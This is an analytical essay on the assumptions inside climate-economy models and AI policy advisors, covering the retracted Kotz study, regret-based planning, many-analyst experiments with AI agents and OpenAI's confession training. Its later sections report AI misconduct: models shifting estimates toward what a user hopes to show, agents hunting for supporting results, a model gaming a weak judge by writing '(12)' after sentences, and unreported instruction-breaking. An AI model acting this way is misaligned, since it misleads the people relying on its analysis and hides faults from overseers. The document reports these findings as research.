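The NGFS took its new damage function from *The economic commitment of climate change*, a paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024). They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. They projected that incomes would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the paper became known for its estimate that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. It also projected that climate change would reduce world output by 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar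 earlier estimates.

*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, August 2025) showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate was close to those in the earlier literature. According to Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, a critic's newsletter, removing Uzbekistan reduces the projected damage for 2100 by about two thirds.

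PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam institute where Kotz and colleagues worked, explains the fault. Someone had converted Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity. The figures from 2000 came from another source, so the data contained a huge jump between 1999 and 2000 that never happened. A standard regression minimises squared errors, so an observation ten times as far from the line counts a hundred times as much, and one false jump can outweigh many ordinary years.

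Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised the separate problem that the original analysis did not properly account for correlation between neighbouring regions, and so treated the data as more informative than they were. For example, if regions came in groups of 16, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, the true margin of error would be √(1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 2.9, times as wide as if every region were independent. Schötz found that the results were not statistically significant after correcting for this.

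When Kotz and colleagues revised their analysis, the median loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They take full responsibility in PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and say they will submit a new version.

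The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that most journals would have asked only for a correction, since the new estimate is so close to the old one. That closeness offers limited reassurance, because Kotz and colleagues changed how the model controls for economic trends as well as correcting the Uzbek data. Comparing the two medians does not show the effect of each change. The medians are also for mid-century, whereas the reduction of two thirds is for 2100. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues replied that correlations faded with distance.

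The Uzbek figures were an error, but treating regions as nearly independent and the choice of trend control were assumptions. A bank that used the NGFS scenarios depended on all three, probably without knowing about any of them.

NGFS (2025) told users to keep the paper's retraction in mind when they interpret its results, and promised an updated method by the end of 2026. In a separate note, NGFS (2025) lists the outputs the paper affected by model and variable, including the series with "Kotz-Wenz" in their names. In late October 2026, the latest entries on the NGFS publications page included no replacement scenarios.

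### Unearned precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the best-known general case against these models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), which calls them "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate with few constraints, that damage functions have no real basis in theory or data, and that the models are no help in assessing the possibility of catastrophe, which matters most for the social cost of carbon. Calculating a figure as precise as $42.60 a tonne from these inputs gives a false impression of how much is known.

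The Weitzman example supports the point about damage functions, at least for high temperatures. Pindyck instead proposed asking experts for rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. That removes the false precision, but an expert's assumptions can be even harder to inspect than those in an equation.

Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argue in *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022) that the models leave out or play down extreme risks, inequality, market failures other than pollution, and the way new technologies become cheaper as people use them. In their view, these omissions make climate action look too expensive and inaction too cheap. In the 2016 version of DICE, for example, the optimal path allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They propose that governments first set a temperature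 limit based on the risks, then use models to work out how to meet it.

Setting a temperature limit directly keeps a doubtful damage function from determining the target. But anyone who chooses 2°C over 1.5°C is still weighing damage against cost, and may do so without writing the weights down. The approach is better if the people who set the limit explain how they chose it.

Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is "wishful extrapolation", such as fitting a model to past climate data and then making firm predictions about unprecedented tipping points. Manski proposes keeping the models, running them under every credible assumption, and choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret in a given case is how much worse it turns out than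 the best policy available in that case.

In this invented example, the costs combine emission cuts and climate damage, as a share of output.

| Policy | Cost if damage is mild | Cost if damage is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 3% | 11% | 5 points |
| Steep cuts | 4% | 6% | 1 point |

Steep cuts cost one point more than necessary if damage is mild, and moderate cuts cost five points more than necessary if it is severe. The rule therefore selects steep cuts, and applying it doesn't require a probability of severe damage. Someone who had estimated that probability would choose moderate cuts only if it were below one in six.

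Manski and co-authors have applied the rule to uncertainty about both the climate and the discount rate. It handles disagreement well, but the critical assumption becomes the analyst's choice of cases. If the analyst leaves out the severe case, the rule selects moderate cuts.

### The case for the models

Defenders of the models can accept much of this criticism. They use a model mainly to compare policies under the same stated conditions, and a comparison can hold despite errors that would make a forecast useless. On both damage curves above, for instance, limiting warming to 2°C avoids more damage than limiting it to 2.5°C. But the size of the benefit depends on the curve. Reducing warming from 3°C to 2°C saves 1.9% of output on Weitzman's curve and 1.2% if its last term is removed, so a policy that achieves this reduction at a cost of 1.5% of output is worthwhile only on the full curve.

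The models also force an analyst to state the trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage avoided, which an analyst can leave out of a prose report. Manski criticises two American reports from 2025, a sceptical one for the Department of Energy and a mainstream one from the National Academies, because neither used a framework for weighing the two. In the debate that Chapman, Lamb and colleagues summarise, Rachel Warren defended the models and cited the Stern Review as a case where they informed the British Treasury.

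Bistline and colleagues praise Nordhaus for posting DICE with extensive notes, including on its philosophically contentious assumptions, so that others could test alternatives. Some of those tests found faults. Cai cites work from 2025 that found the climate part of DICE-2016 was poorly calibrated. DICE-2023 has a new climate part.

Researchers can also compare the models with one another. For its latest assessment, the IPCC received more than 2,000 global emission scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed its checks. Nappo considers comparability a key strength because comparing inputs and results reveals assumptions that would otherwise stay obscure. Comparison can also support a conclusion. None of the scenarios that met the 1.5°C target had emissions peaking after 2025, even though different teams had explored many routes, including delayed action. The energy mix varied widely, which suggests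 governments have some freedom to choose it.

Agreement among these scenarios does not show how likely an outcome is, because the models were developed from some of the same earlier models and some teams submitted far more scenarios than others. Nappo concludes that terms such as "the average scenario" have no probabilistic meaning for this collection. An AI advisor would be wrong to average the scenarios and call the result the most likely future, but the IPCC's data format makes that mistake easy.

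Economists can test damage functions, up to a point. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) started with growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which ignore changes in the climate. They adjusted these forecasts for the damage that each published function implied for the weather that actually occurred between 2011 and 2019, and checked whether the forecasts improved. The best functions reduced the average error by up to 0.4 percentage points, or about 6%. Most of that improvement came about because IMF forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so subtracting almost any moderate amount of damage makes them more accurate.

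The test is more informative about extreme estimates. The most severe functions implied that several economies should have shrunk in years when they didn't. Emmerling and colleagues conclude that these functions may overstate near-term damage but may still be valid for the long term. The finding is compatible with the Exeter-led report, since a function can overstate damage at 1°C and understate it at 4°C.

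### Why open code is not enough

Critics could trace the Uzbek error because they had the data, but it still took these specialists 16 months. Bistline and colleagues argue that publishing code and data does not by itself make a model transparent, and that the difficulty of reading code is only one reason.

Critics writing in 2020 found that all the leading models for the social cost of carbon treated each country or region as a unit, with no rich or poor people inside it. The models therefore implicitly assumed that everyone in a country loses the same share of their income to climate damage. Suppose one person earns $90, another earns $10, and climate damage costs them $10 in total. Under this assumption, they lose $9 and $1. If they actually lose $5 each, the poorer person loses half their income. A reader who searched the code would find no line that sets this assumption, because code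 contains only what the modeller put in.

Readers may not recognise that an assumption matters even when they can see it. Older versions of DICE advanced in ten-year steps, as anyone who opened the program could see. Cai cites a finding that this choice alone could raise the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50% compared with yearly steps. Because the step length looks like a technical detail, a policymaker would have had no reason to ask about it.

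Bistline and colleagues add that value judgements are a special case. Readers can see from the code that a model values everyone's dollars equally, but not that philosophers and economists dispute whether it should. Documentation usually omits how the modellers chose between designs, so readers may not realise there was a choice.

Bistline and colleagues recommend that modellers, besides documenting their models in plain English, state what the model leaves out and test the result against other reasonable views, varying several assumptions at once. One objection is that the many results could confuse officials, or persuade them that models can be used to prove anything. Bistline and colleagues reply that officials already receive conflicting results from competing models, and that such tests would at least help them see why the results conflict. Their reply seems right if the tests are few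 and well chosen.

### What carries over to AI advisors

An AI advisor that runs DICE inherits its assumptions, so it should at least name the version. If it fits its own damage curve, it faces the same problem as Nordhaus and Weitzman, because it cannot determine which curve to use at 4°C from records that end at about 1.5°C. Even if it published its script, a minister would still face the difficulties that Bistline and colleagues describe.

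AI advisors may also repeat withdrawn results. Retraction Watch reports that other papers had cited Kotz and colleagues 168 times by the day of the retraction, and the press covered the paper widely. A language model may have learned the 19% figure from text written before the retraction. The NGFS could list the affected outputs because it knew where its damage function came from, but a figure recalled from training comes with no record of its source.

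The biggest difference is that a published model has fixed equations, while an AI advisor may build a new model for each request. Weitzman could study the damage function in DICE and publish an objection, others could test it, and anyone who used DICE later could look up what they found. An AI advisor might use a squared damage curve for one ministry and a curve that affects growth for another. A flaw that a reviewer finds in one of these models may not exist in the next, which may have a different flaw.

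Comparing projections also works less well with AI advisors than with climate-economy models. If a ministry asks the same advisor ten times and gets ten similar answers, their agreement is even weaker evidence than agreement between climate-economy models derived from the same earlier models, because all ten answers come from one system with the same training. Agreement between different companies' systems is better evidence, though those systems have probably learned from much of the same text.

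Bistline and colleagues worry about the time and computing power that dozens of extra runs of a large model would take. An AI advisor that has written a short damage model can run it with and without Weitzman's last term in seconds, and report that the loss at 6°C is 50% with the term and 8% without it. But it will only do so if it treats the damage curve as a choice.

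## Which assumptions AI systems make, and how often they state them

Researchers can test whether an AI system treats something as a choice by giving many copies of it the same data and question and comparing what they do. In nearly all such experiments, agents estimate an effect from existing records rather than make projections. The two tasks overlap, because an agent projecting flood losses also has to select records, decide what counts as a loss and pick a statistical model. But analysing past data requires no discount rate or assumption about the next fifty years, so these experiments are better evidence of how agents handle data than of how they make assumptions about the future.

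### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. They told each analyst which quantity to estimate, but let it choose the variables, the statistical model and how to calculate the margin of error. Another language model checked every run for faults such as invented results, and about two thirds passed.

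Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many background variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona, a short description in the prompt of the analyst's attitude. The most sceptical persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most eager one encouraged the analyst to hunt for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the eager persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. Most of this difference came from the encouragement to hunt, because calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. The checking model rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking personas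 and just over a fifth of the others. These rejections reduced the effect of the persona but did not remove it.

When researchers gave analysts one human team's written specification from an earlier study of the football data, the analysts' estimates clustered around that team's result. Specifying the main choices can therefore remove much of the disagreement.

Sometimes one choice accounts for almost all of it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked six questions about how the market had changed. On trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, since dollar volume is the number of shares times their price:

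1.061/0.954 ≈ 1.11

The two results are consistent if the price rose by roughly 11% a year. The agents agreed about the market but defined "volume" differently. A reader with only one of the reports could not have known this.

The table gives the most influential choice for each question and the share of the variance between agents that this choice explains. The quoted spread is the gap between the buying and selling prices on offer, and the realised spread is what a dealer earns once the price has moved.

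| Question | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Which measure of it | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread | How to weight trades | 14% |

A reader would need little more than one stated assumption to understand the answers about volume, but would need several for the last three questions. Among agents that used the same basic measure of market efficiency, a seemingly technical choice changed the median estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%.

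### Agreement from a shared default

A system's default, the choice it makes when nobody has told it what to choose, can differ between models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model used one family of measures, while every agent built on the larger Claude Opus model used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex agents' estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents.

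Someone who had asked only Codex would have found its answers nearly unanimous that volume was falling. This agreement shows that Codex has a strong default interpretation of "volume". The records support the opposite answer equally well if volume means dollars.

Letting agents read one another's work did not help much. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents five top-rated reports. Within some groups of measures the spread collapsed, but for volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they would have moved in one direction.

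Agents running on different models may also share defaults. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight trend line through time. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of 164 human teams calculated relative changes instead, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao caution that their instructions specified an average yearly change, which favours a trend line, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

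In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found more variety. They asked Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and compared the results with those of human teams that had used the same data. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as the human teams, and Claude Code tried about three times as many as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates.

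However, both agents chose a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern Europe in at least one model, but only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs did. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from a well-known earlier paper. If immigration has a different effect in Eastern Europe, most of these runs would miss it, no matter how much they varied in other ways.

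Claude Code also had its own default, which was to include both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving each year in its main model. None of the 342 human models combined the two in this way. A reviewer who relies on knowing the field's habits may therefore overlook an agent's unusual choices.

### Weights on economic outcomes

Data analysis involves few value judgements of the kind needed to make a decision about a sea wall. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) looked for such judgements by asking language models to score economic policies from 0 to 100. Each policy description gave one of two levels for each of seven outcomes: growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, environmental harm and financial stability. Chupilkin applied the 128 possible combinations to five kinds of policy and ran each case 100 times, which produced 64,000 scores from OpenAI's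 GPT-4o mini.

High unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, and environmental harm and inequality by about 14 each. High inflation lowered it by 7, while high growth raised it by only 3. Four other models, tested on a fiscal stimulus, also responded most to unemployment, by 12 to 42 points. Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left on economic policy.

The ranking depends partly on how much each outcome varied. The two growth levels were 1.5 percentage points apart, and the two inflation levels about 3 points apart. If the score changes linearly, a point of growth changed it by about 2.0 and a point of inflation by a nearly equal 2.4. The descriptions gave no amounts for environmental harm, only whether emissions and pollution increased or decreased. The experiment shows that these models apply weights nobody asked for, but it gives weaker support for the label "left-leaning".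 The models are also old, and newer ones may weigh outcomes differently.

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, found a lean in the other direction. They gave 15 models 885 propositions about the economy and compared the answers with those of a standing panel of leading academic economists. Thirteen of the models answered more like market-oriented economists than interventionist ones.

These findings can both be true because Chupilkin stated a policy's consequences and asked for a recommendation, whereas Gürdal and Torul asked mainly about how the economy works. An adviser could believe that markets usually work well and still treat unemployment as the worst outcome. For a finance ministry, a general statement about a model's politics would be much less useful than the weights the model applied to the policy being considered.

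The models chose the panel's most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time. That answer is not always correct, but the models matched it least often where the economists disagreed among themselves. Those questions have more than one defensible answer, so an advisor's default is most likely to matter there. The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of mismatches. They rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists. xAI's Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate and an average confidence of 8.4.

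### Hints about the desired result

Users often reveal what they hope to find. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether this changes an AI system's estimate. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the true effect of merging. By the end of the period, merging had raised prices by 7–10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of 4.17% across all six. A competent analysis that averaged over all departments and the whole period after the merger would find about 2%, because the effect built up slowly.

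Fourteen models received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral version began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices", and the others began "I want to show" that they do, or that they did not. Allen and Peterson measured how far a model gave way as:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure)/neutral estimate

If a model estimated an effect of 2% under the neutral request and 0.5% when the user wanted no effect, its shift would be 0.75. The models with the most accurate neutral estimates, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tended to shift most. The pattern also appeared when the team relabelled the hospitals as shops.

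Allen and Peterson argue that even if "I want to show" is an instruction, and a helpful assistant follows instructions, the assistant could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. This argument is convincing for an advisor to a ministry, which needs the same number whether or not the minister likes it. The link with accuracy is less certain because the evidence comes from 14 models that newer ones have since replaced.

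Giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to change the results it reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and welfare, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' results was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When the team shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes, the gap was still 40% as large as in the real data.

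In the first round of the logs, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. In one pair of logs, both agents found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded this as a consistent result. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Each response is defensible, but ten rounds of such steps made the results diverge, and the choice of a final model widened the gap.

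Little of this was visible in the finished work. AI reviewers who read a summary of the chosen model found no major error in 86% of cases, and a majority of human experts agreed in 31 of the 40 cases they checked. The reviewers could see the reported model's variables and sample, but a sound model can still be the one with the most favourable result out of a hundred.

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief, but the average estimates hardly changed. Differences in study design may explain why Miao and colleagues found otherwise. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, rather than two opposing beliefs, and averaged every estimate from each run. Miao and colleagues looked at the single model each agent selected after a long search.

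In a stronger prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, the number of such runs rose only from three in 20 to five.

The main change was in how Claude Code decided what counted as support, so someone who checked only the coefficients would have found nothing wrong. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans set a decision rule in advance, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and statistically significant. Under the stronger prompt only 8 did, and most runs without a rule ended with a finding of support. A decision rule is an assumption about how much evidence is enough, and Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement when they decide this.

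### Data from the wrong date

Projections start from recent figures, and a model that recalls them from training may be unable to identify which version it is using. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no internet access, for quarterly American statistics going back to the 1940s. Its figures for unemployment and consumer prices were close to the published ones, but it missed many of the short-term swings in GDP growth.

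Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first release. Whether Crane and colleagues asked for the first figure or the revised one, the model gave a mixture of the two. For example, if an agency first reported growth of 1% and later revised it to 3%, the model might give 2%, a figure nobody published. The researchers also found signs that figures from later quarters affected the model's answer for an earlier one.

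The model also recalled release dates imprecisely. It often got a date right or missed by a few days, but across all the major statistics, it was likely on any given day to treat at least one unpublished figure as already available. Changing the prompt to prevent errors in one direction caused more errors in the other. These errors matter most when testing an advisor on past events, because the advisor may seem to have predicted something it had read about. An advisor that looks up current data avoids much of the problem if it records which release it used.

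### What the responses state

Whether a system states its assumptions is separate from which ones it makes. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), in which Zhang and Coston asked models to write code for predicting risk and to explain it. One setting is a child-welfare hotline, where workers deciding whether to investigate a report need to know how likely the child is to be reported again if nobody steps in. But the records also include children whom an investigation helped.

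Suppose 100 children have identical records. Eight of the 80 children whom workers investigated were reported again, as were eight of the 20 they did not investigate. A program trained on all 100 predicts a 16% risk of another report, but the risk without an investigation was 40%. The program's projection has the wrong baseline, because it would rate these children as fairly safe when past investigations had lowered the average risk.

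Zhang and Coston accepted several solutions. The simplest is to train only on the children whom nobody investigated:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

X is what the record contains, T is 1 if workers investigated and 0 if not, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. The equation holds only if, among children with the same record, the workers' decision was unrelated to the child's risk. If workers did not investigate the 20 children who sounded safest on the telephone, the true risk for the whole group is above 40%. The equation also requires that some children of every kind were not investigated.

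The experiment covered 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and three settings: child welfare, a health programme for patients with complex needs, and job training. The team collected 9,240 responses to seven prompts, which ranged from a bare description of the task to full instructions. A language model graded the code and explanations without running the code. For 105 responses from the newer models, a human also judged whether the code modelled the right target, and agreed with the language model on 104.

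With the bare prompt, the six older models never solved the problem in child welfare or health. The five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did better but often named the problem without solving it.

| Newer models, bare prompt | Explanation names the problem | Code solves it | Named but not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 80% | 23% | 57% |
| Health programme | 42% | 2% | 40% |
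| Job training | 81% | 78% | 14% |

In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases in the last column, the response warned explicitly that its code did not predict outcomes without an investigation. A careful reader would know not to use the predictions for screening. The other 23 responses, and 35 of the 60 in the health setting, mentioned the problem without such a warning, so a reader could easily assume the code had dealt with it.

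The models did much better on job training. The data come from a study that economists have discussed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that literature. If they are right, an advisor may handle a famous problem well but overlook the same problem in a ministry's own records.

A few sentences of context made a large difference. When the prompt explained in plain language, without naming a statistical method, how the decision affects outcomes and when officials would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses. The older models did so in only 51–57%. The older models also made misleading claims in 8.1% of responses to the prompts with context, usually that the code predicted the right outcome when it did not, compared with 0.15% for the newer models.

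When the newer models used a correct method, they usually did not state its assumptions. They all followed an instruction to train only on the cases without an intervention, but only 21.1% of their responses named any assumption that the method requires. Among older models that followed the instruction, the figure was 2.4%. The newer models' best result was 36%, in child welfare, largely because of Claude Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses there. The other four newer models together did so in 25 of 120.

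A user who specifies the method may already know what it assumes, or may have copied the instruction from a manual. The person who later reads the output may know nothing about the method. Explanations were also less informative when the prompt specified the method. In child welfare, 72% of the newer models' responses explained why past decisions distort the records, compared with all of them when the prompt supplied context. An office that standardises its method by writing it into every prompt could therefore get more consistent code with less explanation. Training might change this, as might asking for the assumptions.

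A report can also fail to match its code if the code changes after the writing starts. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents reanalysed data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, and about 23.5% of them edited their final analysis script after they had started writing the report. Many may have corrected the report afterwards, but anyone relying on it should check that it describes the last version of the script.

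Agents could also ask the user instead of assuming. Wen and colleagues examined 203 cases in which junior researchers had rewritten a question after seeing a research agent's answer. In 176 of them, the first version lacked something that the last one contained, most often the period, place or population. The agents in their experiment had difficulty recognising such gaps, and often went ahead without asking even when they recognised one.

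Human researchers also leave important assumptions unstated. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce a published paper on immigration and found four decisions about the sample that appeared in neither the paper nor its supplement, such as how to treat a code for missing income. Once the agents had the original code, they matched every number. Gao and Xiao examined ten published studies from a management journal and found that the choices that could most easily overturn a conclusion were mostly missing from the text. A ministry that replaces a consultant with an AI advisor may therefore lose less disclosure of assumptions than it expects.

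### Tests on projections

Few studies test AI projections directly, and most of those measure either the projected number or its accuracy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), for example, compares models' predictions with the results of economic studies and suggests that fuller descriptions of the studies would improve the predictions. This is consistent with models using default assumptions to fill gaps in the descriptions, but the test does not count those assumptions.

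*Fake Date Tests* (2026) includes a forecast with stated assumptions. The model received American growth and inflation figures for early 2005 and an interest rate of 3%, and had to forecast the rate in May 2006 and explain its answer. It forecast 5%, citing a policy rule from the 1990s under which the Federal Reserve raises rates, usually by a quarter of a point at a time, when growth and inflation are high.

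The reply states its assumption, but the rule implies only that rates will rise. Getting from 3% to 5% takes eight quarter-point steps, and the rule doesn't determine how many there should be. The actual rate in mid-May 2006 was 5%, so the model may have memorized the answer and generated a reason to fit it. A stated assumption is faithful only if it matches what produced the number, and readers can't tell whether it does from the reply alone.

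*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) compares a model's inflation forecasts when it plays an experienced economist with its forecasts when it plays a junior one. The experienced persona makes the model more likely to write like commentators who worry about inflation, and the forecast is part of what it writes. If the model then cites wage pressure to explain a figure such as 4.5%, the explanation comes from the same process as the figure.

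In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200. The German Environment Agency's estimate for 2024 is €300, using a pure rate of time preference of 1%. Eleven models answered €100 or less, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits, which averaged €73 in 2025.

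The gap could come from discounting. If all the damage fell 50 years from now, adding one percentage point to the discount rate would cut €300 to about €180. Or the models may have repeated the permit price, which depends on how many permits governments issue as well as on how much harm a tonne does. The prompt asked for a number, so the answers don't include a discount rate that could show which explanation is right. Most models also gave a higher figure for the cost to society than for what a tonne "should" cost, so a small change in an official's wording could change the figure.

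Some projects make their assumptions explicit by design. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* simulates solar-panel adoption on Irish dairy farms, using settings that people fix before the run. The results moved in the expected order from the conservative setting to the optimistic one. But because the settings were fixed in advance, the simulation provides no evidence about what an unconstrained advisor would do.

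In security, the nearest example is *GroundWork* (2026), a tool that extracts arguments from documents and displays them as a diagram. In one scenario, an intelligence analyst uses it to assess whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years, and to identify the assumptions behind that judgement. The evaluation consists of worked scenarios and expert comments, and does not measure how many assumptions the diagram missed. There seems to be no published count of how often AI advisors state the material assumptions in security, economic or climate projections.

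## Whether models can be trained to state their assumptions

Even when newer models used a correct method, they usually did not state its assumptions, perhaps partly because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. This training can reward only what raters notice. If no rater checks for a discount rate, an answer that omits it scores as well as one that states it.

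*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) collected votes of this kind on data analysis. Users submitted their own task and data, read two complete reports without knowing which model wrote each, and chose one. In 1,751 comparisons, they also picked reasons from a list of labels. They picked "more complete" in 60.9% of these comparisons, "more accurate" in 48.5% and "better charts" in 31.8%. None of the labels was about stating assumptions, though some users may have counted that as completeness.

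Reports with more charts were clearly more likely to win. After controlling for the competing models and eight other features, a report with one standard deviation more charts than its competitor had 1.68 times the odds of winning, which raises a 50% chance to 63%. Word count had no clear effect of its own.

Sun and colleagues also had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these, and the judges did so in 25 to 29. The sample is small, and correctness was a matter of the judges' opinion. Still, a model trained on users' votes would probably be rewarded more for adding another chart than for stating that half of the flood losses fall on foreigners.

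Developers could use language models as judges instead. In their written explanations, the judges favoured reports that stated limitations and the conditions under which conclusions hold. But Sun and colleagues warn that a scoring scheme that heavily rewards explicit qualifications can undervalue insight and clear communication. It might also reward general disclaimers that don't identify any particular assumption.

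### Confession training

OpenAI has tried separating the reward for a good answer from the reward for an honest account of it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and the developers score the answer as usual for correctness, style, helpfulness and so on.
2. A further message asks the model for a report on its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and judgement calls.
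3. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, checking whether it is complete and accurate.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to write reports. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps its reward for the answer and earns a second one for reporting the cheating. In the sea wall case, the model could use the last part of the report to state that its answer used a 4% discount rate and that 2% was also defensible.

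OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own failures, then tested it on tasks that were unlike its training tasks and were designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. The share of failures that went unreported is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

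In another experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

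An independent developer later repeated the word-count experiment with a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Honest reports again became more common with training. They remained common when the developer added to the prompt that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against a score. But when the developer instructed the model to always claim full compliance, only about 3% of its reports on failed answers were honest. The bracket trick never emerged on its own in the small model, so the developer had to ask for a word count after each sentence, which makes the reproduction weak evidence about deliberate cheating.

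It is also unclear whether confession training makes a model more honest. Before the training, GPT-5 Thinking already reported most of its faults when asked. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared reports from before and after a newer version of the training. The reports changed little when nothing had gone wrong, but when something had, the trained model more often tied the fault to a particular broken instruction and less often wrote that it was unsure. Critics have pointed out that OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's reports either, so the training may have made the reports more thorough rather than more honest. More thorough reports would still help with assumptions, because an advisor can omit its discount rate without trying to hide it.

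### When the report says there is nothing to report

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that learned to deceive the judge of its letters will not learn to deceive the judge of its confessions, because telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. To check the admission "the first sentence does not have 12 words", a judge only has to count the words in one sentence, while a judge of the whole letter has to look for every possible fault. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and q the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more if p > q. For example, if the judge accepts half of all false denials, training still favors honesty as long as the judge accepts more than half of true admissions.

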